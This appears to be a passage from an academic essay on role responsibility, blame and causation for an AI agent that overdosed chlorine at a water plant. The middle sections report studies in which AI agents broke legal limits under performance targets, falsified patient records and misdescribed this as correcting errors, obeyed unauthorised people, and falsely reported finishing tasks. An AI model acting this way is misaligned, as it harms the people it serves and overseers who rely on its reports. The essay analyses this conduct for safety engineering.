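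Gardner's account of norms suggests that such a law would have less effect than its wording implies. He argues that a norm can regulate only beings that it can guide, and that such beings must at least be able to cite the norm as a reason for what they did, as a young child can. He reads a rule addressed to something without this ability as a rule for the people who deal with that thing. A statute that ordered "the AI agent" to keep chlorine within the limits would then require the utility and the software firm to make the agent do so. Porter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but Gardner's depends on the agent's abilities rather than its legal status. An agent built on a language model can cite a rule when asked why it acted, but whether the rule really guided it is a question about its capacities.

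The reason about voluntariness is more open to dispute. According to Porter and colleagues, a person acts voluntarily if they could practically have chosen not to cause the outcome, for example because nobody was forcing them. In one respect the chlorine agent met this condition, since nothing forced it to raise the dose and it could have sent a command to hold the dose steady. Its software and inputs determined which command it sent. But if that is enough to make an actor non-voluntary, anyone who believes that brain processes determine what people do would have to regard people as non-voluntary too. The argument therefore needs an explanation of why picking one of several options is a choice for a plant manager but not for the agent. Other philosophers deny moral agency to AI systems because they lack sentience, consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act from their own reasons.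 The lack of that last capacity might provide the explanation. The conclusion may be right, but lack of choice alone does not establish it.

Role obligations may also depend on accepting the role. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) takes up philosopher Michael Hardimon's view that role obligations belong to positions in a social structure, and that people do not freely choose these obligations but have them at least partly through acceptance. A ship's master did not write the list of responsibilities but did accept the job. The chlorine agent did not accept a job in any comparable way, since the utility installed it. This is some reason to think the agent lacks the moral duties of a role, and the argument avoids the problem about determined choices. It does not settle whether the agent can have legal duties, because conscripts have legal duties in a role they may never have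 accepted.

Some engineers assign duties to software as well as to people and firms. *Information requirements for enterprise systems* (2012), a paper on modelling organisations together with their software, defines a responsibility as a duty, held by some agent, to achieve, maintain or avoid a state while conforming to organisational, social and cultural norms. The holder may be an organisation such as the ambulance service, a role such as communication coordinator, or software such as an automated despatcher for emergency vehicles. Under this definition, the chlorine agent has a duty to keep the water within the limits.

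The disagreement is partly about words. The 2012 definition is meant to cover expectations placed on both individuals and systems, and an expectation placed on a despatching program is roughly what Porter and colleagues call a task. Their vocabulary is still better for a safety document, because if "duty" is used for both the ambulance service and its software, a reader cannot tell from the word which of them could owe anything to a patient, and may assume that the program has taken over part of the service's obligation.

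### Four criteria for the chlorine agent's task

Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for a proper task assignment: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the actor's abilities and support, and not conflict with the actor's other tasks or duties. These are criteria for the quality of an assignment, so one that fails them is still an assignment. Gardner similarly holds that, although a norm can regulate only beings it can guide, it may require them to do something they cannot do. An engineer can likewise give an agent an impossible task, which remains one of the agent's tasks until someone corrects it.

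**Clarity.** A-1 is less clear than its two numerical limits suggest. The limits apply to the water, but the agent has only a sensor reading. The engineers did not specify what the agent should do when it must keep raising the dose to hold the reading steady. They also did not specify when the task is suspended. *What's my role?* describes an automated driving system as having the task of driving "whilst activated", which specifies when that task applies. At the plant, nobody has written down whether A-1 still applies after the operator overrides the agent, or whether the agent or the operator has to notice if the override ends.

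The engineers could also require the agent to stop increasing the dose at 1.5 times its usual level, raise an alarm and ask the operator to test a sample by hand. The usual dose gives 2 mg/L, so if the incoming water had not changed, the chlorine would have stopped rising at 3 mg/L. The agent would have reached this cap when the sensor showed two-thirds of the true concentration, while the water was still fit to drink.

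**Context.** To suit its context, an assignment must, among other things, demand effort in proportion to the need. In safety engineering, most of the effort should go to the most harmful risks. The plant's worst mistake here is in F-2, which sets no fixed interval for the firm to maintain the sensor, although both the agent and the operator depend on it. Porter and colleagues write that a ship's cameras should be robust and well maintained because salt on them is foreseeable, and deposits on a chlorine sensor are just as foreseeable. A-1 suits a plant with a clean sensor, but the firm would have to show in its validation that A-1 also suits a plant with a dirty one.

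A machine-learning system makes this harder to show. Its developers train it to achieve a goal without complete instructions, so it may do well in conditions like those in its training and fail in a combination of conditions that nobody tested. The collision-avoidance system at sea had been trained on degraded camera images, but not on equally degraded images of a vessel at an unusual angle. Porter and colleagues ask when engineers have done enough to make such a system safe, and leave the question open. A useful partial answer is to state the conditions in which the task applies, so that someone else takes over when those conditions don't hold.

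A task is **achievable** only if the actor has both the ability and the support to perform it. Porter and colleagues give the example of a human who is unrealistically expected to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. The criterion has the same two parts as Hart's account of who may fairly be punished. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, explains that Hart counted as guilty only those who had the normal capacities to do what the law requires and a fair opportunity to exercise them.

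On the night of the overdose, the agent mostly lacked the opportunity to prevent it, because its only sensor was wrong. But it did have a record of its own rising doses, which a more capable agent might have taken as a warning. The utility could have made the task achievable for a less capable agent by paying for a second sensor.

*A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018) builds the distinction into a formal model. When an organisation makes a role responsible for an objective, the agents in that role take the initiative to achieve it. An organisation can be "well-defined" without being "successful", because success also requires the capabilities to achieve each objective. The plant's list could be well-defined but not successful. The model assumes that agents act on their responsibilities, so it suits duties, which their holders may neglect, less well than tasks that software performs automatically.

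**Freedom from conflict.** Porter and colleagues give the example of an engineer who has to deliver a product on time when doing so conflicts with a duty to make it safe. Conflicts may stay hidden for a long time. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, a woman supervises students and has a contract with a funder. She manages both roles easily until a student needs urgent help on the day the funder expects a piece of work.

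A-1 contains a conflict of this kind because it serves both the upper and the lower limit. When the reading is accurate, any dose that keeps it between 0.5 and 4 mg/L satisfies both. Once the agent has reason to doubt the reading, it cannot be sure that any dose will. For example, if the reading falls after heavy rain, the sensor may be dirty, and more chlorine would be dangerous. Or the rain may have washed organic matter into the source, which uses up chlorine, so the water needs more. Stopping at 1.5 times the usual dose protects people in the first case but could leave germs alive in the second, so the cap has to come with a test by hand.

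The criterion has a gap when the actor is an AI system. It should prevent assignments that require unlawful or unethical conduct. For a human engineer it does, because such an assignment would conflict with the engineer's own duties, but an actor that can hold only tasks has no such duties. If the utility's managers told the agent to leave high readings out of its reports to the regulator, the instruction could be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the agent's other tasks, so all four criteria, read literally, would allow it. For AI agents, the criteria should also require that a task not conflict with the duties of whoever assigns it or whoever relies on its being done. The managers' instruction would then fail, because the utility has a duty to report the readings.

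### Which assignments Hart would have called responsibilities

In ordinary speech, a properly assigned task is not always a responsibility. Hart suggested, as a description of usage and not a rule, that people use the word for relatively complex or extensive duties, which cover an area that requires care and attention over a long period. They don't use it for a simple duty to do one particular thing on one occasion. In his example, a soldier who has to keep the camp clean and tidy for a general's inspection has a responsibility, while a soldier ordered to remove a piece of paper from the general's path has at most a duty.

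STPA has no such threshold, and its "responsibilities" range from slowing a wheel to deciding whether an aircraft should brake. We can sort them with Hart's test as follows, applying it to tasks instead of the duties he had in mind.

| Assignment | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel brake, R-1: slow the wheels on command | One simple act each time, with no choice about how | Not a responsibility |
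| Brake computer, R-3 and R-4: pulse the brakes in a skid, and brake automatically after landing | Fast adjustment for a short time, after a fixed trigger | Doubtful, probably not |
| AI agent, A-2: raise an alarm if the reading leaves the limits | One specific act in one specific situation | Not a responsibility |
| AI agent, A-1: set the dose so that the water stays within the limits | Choosing doses day and night between two limits, in conditions nobody listed beforehand | A responsibility, if the agent can take care |

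The brake computer is the hardest to place. It does more than the brakes, but its designers made nearly all the decisions in advance, and each episode is over in seconds. Duration alone is not a sufficient test either, since a thermostat may hold a room at the same temperature for twenty years without anyone thinking that it has a sphere of responsibility. A-1 differs because the engineers specified a state to maintain and left the agent to work out the acts. *Information requirements for enterprise systems* similarly describes responsibilities as achieving, maintaining or avoiding states by means the holder chooses.

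An agent can fail the condition in the last row of the table. "Care" can mean adjusting one's conduct to the risk, as a driver does on an icy road. An agent could do this without caring about anyone, for example by making smaller changes to the dose when its evidence is poor. The chlorine agent instead raised the dose as confidently on a bad reading as on a good one. "Care" can also mean minding what happens to the people who drink the water. Hart's soldier may not care about the general in this sense and is still responsible for the camp, so care in the first, weaker sense should be enough.

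Passing the test doesn't make A-1 a duty, because Hart was sorting the duties of people who already had them. The test does explain why it sounds natural to call the agent responsible for the chlorine but strange to call the wheel brake responsible for the runway. An engineer can check a brake against a list of the acts it must perform, but no such list exists for A-1. The utility therefore has to judge the agent by the state of the water and the quality of its decisions, which takes more supervision than a component needs.

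### Authority over a valve

The discussion so far has based the agent's duties on what kind of thing the agent is. The legal scholar Cane gives a reason to start elsewhere, because he bases the role-responsibility of public institutions on authority and power, not on capacity. A minister is responsible for a department because of the position, whatever the minister's talents, and answers to parliament for work done mostly by other people. Cane adds in his notes that doing one's personal best may not be enough, and that ministers are free to take credit for what others do in their name.

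Suppose that after the accident the utility lets the agent close the valve on the outgoing main without asking the operator. The agent's sensor, software and abilities are unchanged, but on an account like Cane's its role has changed, because it now has power over whether the water reaches households. Making the agent responsible for SC-3, the constraint that unsafe water must not reach households, would have been pointless before, because it could not stop the water. Leaving that responsibility with the operator alone would now be a mistake, since the operator may be working on another part of the plant when the valve closes or fails to close.

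The example supports the modest rule that whoever assigns responsibilities should match them to the holder's powers. Woods Hole's procedure sets out the master's responsibilities and authority together, and Leveson calls for the same match in organisations. The example also weakens the simple objection that an AI agent should not have a safety role because it does not understand what water is for. Cane could reply that role-responsibility in public institutions does not depend on anyone's understanding.

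The reply works for ministries, but there are several obstacles to extending it to the valve. One is that power over a valve is physical, while a minister's authority entitles her to make decisions that other people have to accept. The utility could give the agent something like this authority by ordering the operator not to reopen the valve until the water has been retested. The operator would then have to respect the agent's decision, but only because the utility had ordered him to.

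In this arrangement the agent is more like an official in the department than like the minister. The official signs letters in the minister's name, and the minister answers for them. Likewise, if the agent closes the valve when nothing is wrong and the town loses its water for a day, the utility has to answer for it because the agent acted in the utility's name. The comparison to public office, which seemed to support giving the agent a responsibility of its own, also supports leaving the responsibility with the utility.

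A second obstacle is the difference between what an office is based on and who can fill it. A minister's department does not lose its responsibilities when the minister falls ill or turns out to be incompetent, so the responsibilities cannot rest on that person's capacities. But the office may still need someone with such capacities in order to work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats the responsibilities of a role separately from whether someone is a normal moral agent, but this does not show that one can exist without the other.

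Gardner gives a reason to think that an AI agent cannot hold legal powers. A legal power is an ability that depends on a norm. In an example he takes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, a police chief who says the words of a wedding ceremony does not marry anyone, because the law has not given him that power. On Gardner's account, norms can confer legal powers only on beings that norms can guide. A ministry meets this condition through its members, but an AI agent has no members and would have to meet it by itself.

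Cane also holds that basing role-responsibility on authority has significant implications for liability-responsibility, which he divides into attribution, accountability and liability. Anyone applying his argument to the agent would have to explain what happens to these three when software holds the authority. Whether a duty can exist without a sanction is a further question, but the plant's engineers need an entry for the valve before it is answered. The entry should give the agent the task of closing the valve, state which readings permit it to do so, and name the person or firm whose authority it is using.

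## Which capacities a safety role needs and which AI agents have shown

Before the engineers let the agent close the valve, they need to know whether it will do so reliably. If it fails, the households may want to know whether they can fairly blame it. Both questions depend on the agent's capacities, but answering one does not answer the other. A dosing pump may work reliably for years, but nobody would blame it if it stopped. People could rightly blame a new operator for falsifying the log, even if he did not yet know how to run the plant.

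### Hart's conditions for punishment

Hart's rule was that courts may punish only people who had the normal capacities to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them. Those capacities are understanding, reasoning and control of conduct. In *Responsibility without Consciousness*, the legal scholar Lacey (2016) traces the idea that responsibility rests on a cognitive and a volitional capacity back at least to Aristotle. Hart's understanding and reasoning are cognitive, and his control of conduct is volitional.

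Greenberg's *'But What Does that Say About Me?'* explains that Hart worked out the rule while defending punishment for negligence. His opponents held that punishing someone who never noticed the danger is punishing without fault. Hart imagined an argument over a broken vase in which one person says he just didn't think and the other replies that he should have thought. Most people would accept the reply. Hart's explanation was that someone who fails to think may still have the capacity to think, which includes remembering what he has to do and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Hart would say "he could not have helped it" only with evidence, such as that the man's memory was defective or that repeated instructions and punishment had achieved nothing.

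Repeated failure despite correction is evidence about both whether an agent has the capacities a role requires and whether it can be blamed for failing in that role. If an operator opens the wrong valve every week despite his supervisor's corrections, his record is, on Hart's account, a reason both to blame him less and to take him off the job. Similarly, if an AI agent keeps ignoring an instruction, its engineers can remove it based on that record alone, without deciding whether it could have followed the instruction.

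Fair opportunity depends on the situation rather than the person. An operator with perfect eyesight has no fair opportunity to read a gauge in the dark. According to Nayfeld's *Criminal responsibility*, Hart based his rule on liberty and justice, not on utility. The rule would therefore protect people who could not have obeyed, even if punishing them did some good.

Some theorists think the idea of fair opportunity adds nothing if a person had the relevant capacities and the situation left him in control. *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered* (2023) makes this objection to the philosopher David Brink, who gives the idea a central place. The objection may be right about the theory, but it is still useful to distinguish capacities from control at the plant because failures in each need different repairs. If a dirty sensor takes away the agent's control of the situation, a technician can clean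 it, but cleaning the sensor does not help if the agent ignores limits.

A task requires a certain level of performance. The engineers want to know how often, and in which conditions, the agent keeps the water within the limits, regardless of how it does so. Blame instead concerns whether the actor could have done what was required on a particular occasion.

| | For the chlorine task | For blame after the overdose |
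|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A process model accurate enough to choose safe doses | Grasping that people drink the water and that the limits protect them |
| Reasoning | Working out a dose, and noticing readings that do not fit together | Weighing the limits against other reasons for acting |
| Control of conduct | Staying within the limits whatever other goals it has | Being able to act on that judgement on the night |
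| Opportunity | A working sensor and enough time | A fair chance to avoid the overdose |

Engineers can test most of the middle column. Recent studies of AI agents are mainly relevant to that column, though some results are also relevant to the last one.

### How often an agent succeeds

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times skilled professionals on over a hundred software tasks, then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the time at which the curve predicts an 80% chance.

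OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, which tdo (2025) cites in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore cut the task length by a factor of more than five.

A water utility would want a success rate far above 80%. Extending a curve through those two points to 99%, assuming difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR publishes no 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and the result would depend heavily on details of method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of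 human time. The extended curve passes through that range, so the half-minute estimate could be badly wrong.

Task length is a smaller problem for the chlorine agent than reliability. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and dosing is also a short task that the agent repeats day and night. Suppose it sets the dose every ten minutes, and each setting has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The agent would then have about a 24% chance (0.99^144) of getting all 144 settings right in a day. At 99.99% per setting, it would still set a wrong dose about once every ten weeks.

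But the assumption of independence is doubtful. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the chlorine agent's failures cluster in the same way, it might dose correctly through an ordinary summer and get it wrong every time heavy rain washes organic matter into the source, a pattern that an average success rate would not show.

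Agents' success also varies widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's own coding agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI was assessing its own tools, and it warns that the estimates give only a partial picture. Still, they are a reason not to infer an agent's fitness for one job from its record in another.

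METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Whether the chlorine agent holds a reading at 2 mg/L is easy to check automatically, but on a bad night it also needs to judge whether to believe the reading, which is harder to check.

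### Keeping a limit when the goal pushes against it

Most tests of AI agents measure only whether the agent reached its goal. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) criticises this because an agent can score well by ignoring a safety rule that slows it down. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that attaches safety policies to 375 tasks on websites. On average, the agents' completion rate fell by more than a third when only tasks completed within the policies were counted.

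The worrying case at the water plant is a goal that conflicts with a limit. If the utility asked the agent to spend less on chlorine, each saving would bring the chlorine level closer to the minimum of 0.5 mg/L. Two groups of researchers have studied conflicts of this kind, though not at a water plant.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which an agent has a role, explicit ethical or legal limits, and a performance target that it cannot easily reach within those limits. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients are eligible. One model altered the records of the other 25 and described this as correcting errors, although nothing suggested that the records were wrong.

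Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the result and one that only makes it attractive. The researchers ran 12 models through both, and a panel of AI models scored each run for intentional violations. The share of runs with a violation ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for xAI's Grok 4.20, and nine of the 12 models had rates of 25% or more. Claude had no violations in 80 runs, but the researchers calculate that its true failure rate across such scenarios could still be as high as 8.8%. No human checked the scores, though the AI judges mostly agreed with one another. Li and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate how often agents misbehave in real use.

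They also compared nine of the models with their predecessors. By their point estimates, five product families had improved and four had got worse. OpenAI's rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, an increase too large to be explained by chance. The plant's list requires the software firm to validate the agent after every update, and these results are a good reason to keep that requirement even when the new model is more capable.

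*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) comes closer to showing what makes an agent break a limit. The agents in the study set wages and prices, made trades and advised clients, subject to limits taken from actual laws and regulations. Across 828 cases, eight models broke a limit in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. One limit capped how much of a fund an agent could put into a risky asset. When the user explicitly asked for a trade above the cap, all eight models refused every time. When nobody asked for such a trade and the agents had only a target for returns, two models broke the cap in 92% and 94% of their actions.

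The researchers also ran the agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier periods. They made the target harder every ten periods in one run and kept it at its first level in a matched run. In the last ten periods of the harder run, the target for labour costs was 2,200 yuan, which no lawful wage could meet because the legal minimum in the simulation was 2,320 yuan. The table gives the percentage of actions that broke the limit.

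| Model | Fund cap, periods 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | Wage floor, periods 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 20 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average of all eight | 0 | 87.5 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 43.8 |

In the matched runs, no model broke either limit in any period. Only the target differed, so the harder target must have caused the violations.

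GPT-5.4 never paid an illegal wage, even when its target required one, but it broke the fund cap in every action as soon as the target required that. Keeping limits does not seem to be a general trait of a model, so the engineers at the plant would have to test the agent specifically on the chlorine limits, with the cost target the utility means to give it. They also could not count on early warning. Seven of the eight models went from full compliance with the fund cap to breaking it in at least 90% of their actions within a single step, so a supervisor watching for a slow decline would have noticed only afterwards.

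Whoever sets such a target is partly at fault, because it makes the assignment unachievable. But a conscientious human manager would miss the target and say why. Most of the agents met it instead, which is a failure of the kind of control the task requires. Ling and colleagues studied money in simulated markets. An agent may be more cautious about a limit on a poisonous chemical, but that should not be assumed without a test.

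### Whose instructions count

An agent in a control structure also has to know who may command it. For example, only the operator, not a visiting contractor, can override the chlorine agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested this with working agents instead of scripted scenarios. They gave six agents, built on two language models, their own email accounts, stored memory and nearly unrestricted use of a computer. Each agent had an owner with authority over it. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

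The agents sometimes obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information to the wrong person, and accepted an impostor as the owner. One agent disabled its own email program to protect a secret and never properly checked whether the secret was gone. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. This failure would be especially dangerous at the plant, where the operator relies on the agent's reports for feedback. If the agent falsely reported reducing the dose, the operator would have no reason to step in.

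Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy on which a level-two agent can carry out well-defined jobs by itself, and a level-three agent can also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. They place their agents at level two. The chlorine agent needs the level-three ability, because its task is safe only if it hands over when it has reason to doubt its sensor.

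The study was a search for weaknesses, so it shows that these failures can happen but not how often. The software that ran the agents was unreliable, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents also resisted some attempts to misuse them, such as a request to help forge an email. An agent that takes readings from one sensor and orders from one operator would have fewer chances to go wrong than one with an open inbox. But its situation becomes more like the one in the study as the utility adds channels through which people can instruct it.

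### Whether the agent could have done otherwise

None of this settles whether anyone could fairly blame an agent for failing. Porter and colleagues say no one could, because AI systems cannot choose to act differently. But if that means only that software and inputs determine the agent's command, the same reasoning could excuse people too.

*Criminal Responsibility and Causal Determinism* (2016) notes that Hart, facing the same threat, took determinism to be the claim that human conduct is subject to scientific laws. His test of whether a person could have helped what he did depends on the person's memory, powers of attention and response to instruction, not on whether determinism is true. A doctor or an employer can investigate these capacities. Hart thought that in some cases we can say "he could have thought about what he was doing" as confidently as we say of a deliberate wrongdoer that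 he could have done otherwise. If "could" has this ordinary meaning, someone has to examine what an AI agent can do to judge whether it could have acted otherwise, and knowing that it is a program is not enough.

A court cannot return a driver to the moment before his accident, but engineers can do something similar with AI models. Ling and colleagues ran the same models twice, changing only the target. Someone who thinks agents have Hart's capacities might take the matched runs as proof that the models could keep the fund cap. A sceptic would reply that a thermostat also behaves differently at a different setting. They disagree about whether the models' behaviour changes because the reasons change, or because the input changes in some way unrelated to reasons.

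In Greenberg's summary, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held people responsible for conduct that results from their powers to respond to reasons, whether these powers work properly or malfunction. Raz dropped the requirement that the person could have done otherwise. A driver who forgets to check his brakes and runs into the car ahead is responsible, because forgetting is a malfunction of powers he has. He is not responsible if something has suspended those powers altogether, as sleep or a drug might, or if the action lay outside what Raz called his "domain of secure competence", the range of things he can do easily.

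On this view an agent's reliability matters for blame as well as for the job. If an agent kept the chlorine limits for years and missed them once, the miss would at least resemble the driver's lapse of memory. GPT-5.4, by contrast, broke the fund cap every time under the harder target, so one could well say that resisting such a target lay outside its secure competence. But it also refused every time a user asked it to break the cap. A trader who respects a limit while his supervisor is discussing it but ignores it while chasing a bonus has no excuse, and this comparison favours the view that the model had the power to keep the cap and did not use it.

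After each violation, Li and colleagues asked the model to judge the run as if it were an outside assessor. Of the 11 models that had committed violations, seven condemned at least 82% of their own. So the models could often tell that the conduct was wrong but had not acted on that judgment. In Hart's terms they showed understanding without control, but that description fits both the compulsive, who cannot do what he knows is right and whom Hart would excuse, and the ordinary wrongdoer, who could do it but does not. The percentages do not show which kind the models resemble, and a verdict given after the event does not prove that the model understood the wrong while it was acting.

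Gardner based responsibility on the ability to explain oneself, however badly. The model that altered the patients' records gave a bad explanation, which on his account might be enough to show that ability. It is unclear, though, whether the stated reason helped produce the act or was just a plausible sentence to go with it. People also invent reasons afterwards, but we have good grounds for thinking that they sometimes act on the reasons they give.

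Another result counts against agents. Two of the scenarios gave them almost the same task, checking experimental data against a statistical threshold and writing a report. The models cheated in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission and in 4.5% when it was for a research grant renewal. The reasons for honesty are the same in both cases, so an agent that responded to them should behave about equally well in both, unless it saw a difference in what was at stake. The result shows that the models can be highly sensitive to something other than the reason that matters. It does not show that they lack the power to respond to that reason, since people too are more honest in some settings than in others.

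Lacey discusses the philosopher George Sher, who argued that people can be responsible for what they were not aware of. On his view, a person is responsible if she had evidence that an act was wrong, fell below an acceptable standard, and did so because of her own settled attitudes and traits. This gives only limited support to the idea that an AI agent without consciousness could be responsible. Lacey takes human consciousness as given, and her examples are people who missed some particular fact, such as Jane Austen's Emma, who fails to see whom Mr Elton is courting. Emma can be responsible without noticing his intentions, but this doesn't show whether something that never notices anything could be.

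Greenberg gives what seems to be a better reason not to blame agents than the claim that they cannot choose. He argues that neither Hart nor Raz explains why a failure to use one's capacities should always reflect badly on a person. On his view, blame also requires that the failure show ill will or too little good will towards others. An agent might then respond to reasons well enough to be responsible in Raz's sense and still not be blameworthy, because it has no attitude towards the households. This argument is weakened by the difficulty of establishing attitudes from outside. A model that falsifies 25 medical records to meet a quota behaves as someone who cared little about the patients would, but we cannot tell from either benchmark whether it has any attitude towards them.

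The dispute matters less for the overdose itself, because the agent mostly lacked the opportunity to prevent it. But the agent did have the record of its rising doses, and one might say "you should have thought" to a human with that record. The software firm can test whether the same could be said of the agent by feeding it the night's readings many times, perhaps with small variations, and counting how often it comes to doubt the sensor. If it does so in most runs, the agent had the capacity and failed to use it that night. If it never does, the utility gave the job to an agent that could not do it with one sensor, and the people who chose the agent and the sensor have to explain why.

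## From a failed task to a harm: the AI agent as a cause

The agent was a cause of the overdose, as a storm or a stuck valve can be, whether or not it could have detected that its sensor might be wrong. This matters to the households because courts rarely hold a party liable for a harm without some causal link between the two.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the thing in question. This test works well enough for the overdose, since the water would have contained 2 mg/L if the agent had kept the dose at its usual level. It works badly when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two people light separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The house would have burned without the first fire and also without the second, so by this test neither fire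 caused the loss.

The American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in 1985, building on *Causation in the Law* by Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The first fire, the dry timber and the absence of firefighters were together enough to destroy the house. That set does not include the second fire, so it would not have been sufficient without the first fire, which is therefore a cause. The same reasoning makes the second fire a cause.

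For the overdose, let the outcome be that water with more than 4 mg/L of chlorine leaves the plant. Four conditions were sufficient:

- The sensor shows a fifth of the true concentration.
- The agent raises the dose until the reading is 2 mg/L.
- The pump adds as much chlorine as the agent orders.
- Nobody lowers the dose or stops the outflow.

Together the four conditions put 10 mg/L into the water, and each was necessary to the set. With an accurate sensor, the agent would have held the water at 2 mg/L. If the operator had set the usual dose by hand, or had stopped the outflow in time, the other three conditions would not have been enough. The pump was necessary too, although it did exactly what the agent ordered.

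The software firm's failure to clean the sensor is also a cause, but this is harder to show. The omission looks redundant because the set already includes a sensor that shows a fifth of the true value, and it makes no difference who neglected it. The sensor gave that false reading because deposits built up on it and nobody removed them. If these two conditions replace the false reading, which is the first condition on the list, the new set is still sufficient and the firm's omission is a necessary part of it.

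But the NESS test alone counts too many omissions as causes. The firm did not clean the sensor, and neither did the mayor or the town's dentist, and the overdose would not have happened if either of them had. People usually count an omission as a cause only if the person was supposed to act, and the plant's list of assigned responsibilities determines who was. Under F-2 the firm was responsible for the sensor, and under O-2 the operator was responsible for the override, but the dentist had no assigned responsibility. The causal sense of "responsible" therefore depends partly on the role sense, at least for omissions.

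That night the but-for test and the NESS test give the same answers. They would differ if a leaking tank had also added 6 mg/L to the water downstream of the sensor. The water would then have contained 8 mg/L without the agent's overdose and 10 mg/L without the leak. Both concentrations are over the limit, so neither the overdose nor the leak was necessary for breaking it. Both therefore fail the but-for test, although they pass the NESS test.

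We learn little about the agent in particular from its passing this test. A simple program that aimed for the same reading would have raised the dose in the same way and been a cause in the same sense.

### Many causes and no root cause

The NESS test lists causes without ranking them, so it avoids the kind of root-cause chain that Dobbe objected to. An investigator who follows such a chain back from the overdose reaches the dirty sensor, then the missed cleaning, then the contract that set no cleaning interval, then whoever wrote the contract. Nothing in the chain shows where to stop. An engineer may stop at the sensor because she can replace it, and a lawyer may stop at the firm because it can pay.

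STAMP and the NESS test still address different questions about the accident. An investigator using the NESS test asks which of the conditions that actually held that night helped to produce the outcome. An investigator using STAMP asks which safety constraint failed, what control should have enforced it, and why each controller's action seemed right given its process model. At the plant, the STAMP questions quickly lead to the missing comparison between dose and reading. Nobody was supposed to make that comparison, so a search for people's failures would probably miss it.

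The utility can repair its control structure without deciding who caused what, but a court has to connect a party to the harm before ordering that party to pay. Someone therefore has to use the engineers' list of assigned responsibilities to work out which parties may be liable for the accident.

### Relabelling a failed task

Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, propose a way to do this with diagrams. They want safety engineers to include the diagrams in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Project managers already chart who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each high-level job, but Ryan and colleagues find these charts too coarse for the supply chain behind a machine-learning system.

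Each diagram links actors to "occurrences" (decisions, actions or omissions) and to the resources those occurrences produce or use, such as a warning or a training manual. An asterisk marks an occurrence that belongs to an AI system. Other links show when one actor is subordinate to another or uses another's output.

The engineers draw two models. The first contains the planned roles, tasks and duties. In the second, they attach a guideword, such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient", to each task that went wrong or might go wrong, and relabel the responsibility of the actor who had it. If that actor is a person or institution, the new label can be causal responsibility, moral responsibility or some form of legal liability, but an AI system can only be given causal responsibility. If an actor did its task as expected, its label may not need to change, even though the outcome was bad.

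Ryan and colleagues use "moral responsibility" to mean answerability. *What's my role?*, an earlier version of their paper, had divided moral responsibility into accountability and attributability. They changed this because safety practitioners found praise and blame too condemnatory for a field that relies on people to report their mistakes. Some risk always remains, and an engineer who reduced it as far as was reasonable may have a good answer when asked to justify her work.

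Applied to the overdose, the rule gives a second model like this:

| Failed task | Actor | New label |
|---|---|---|
| A-1, too much: setting the chlorine dose* | AI agent | Cause only |
| F-2, late: maintaining the sensor | Software firm | Cause, and answerable |
| O-1, possibly insufficient: watching the dose and the reading | Operator | Depends on whether he fell short |

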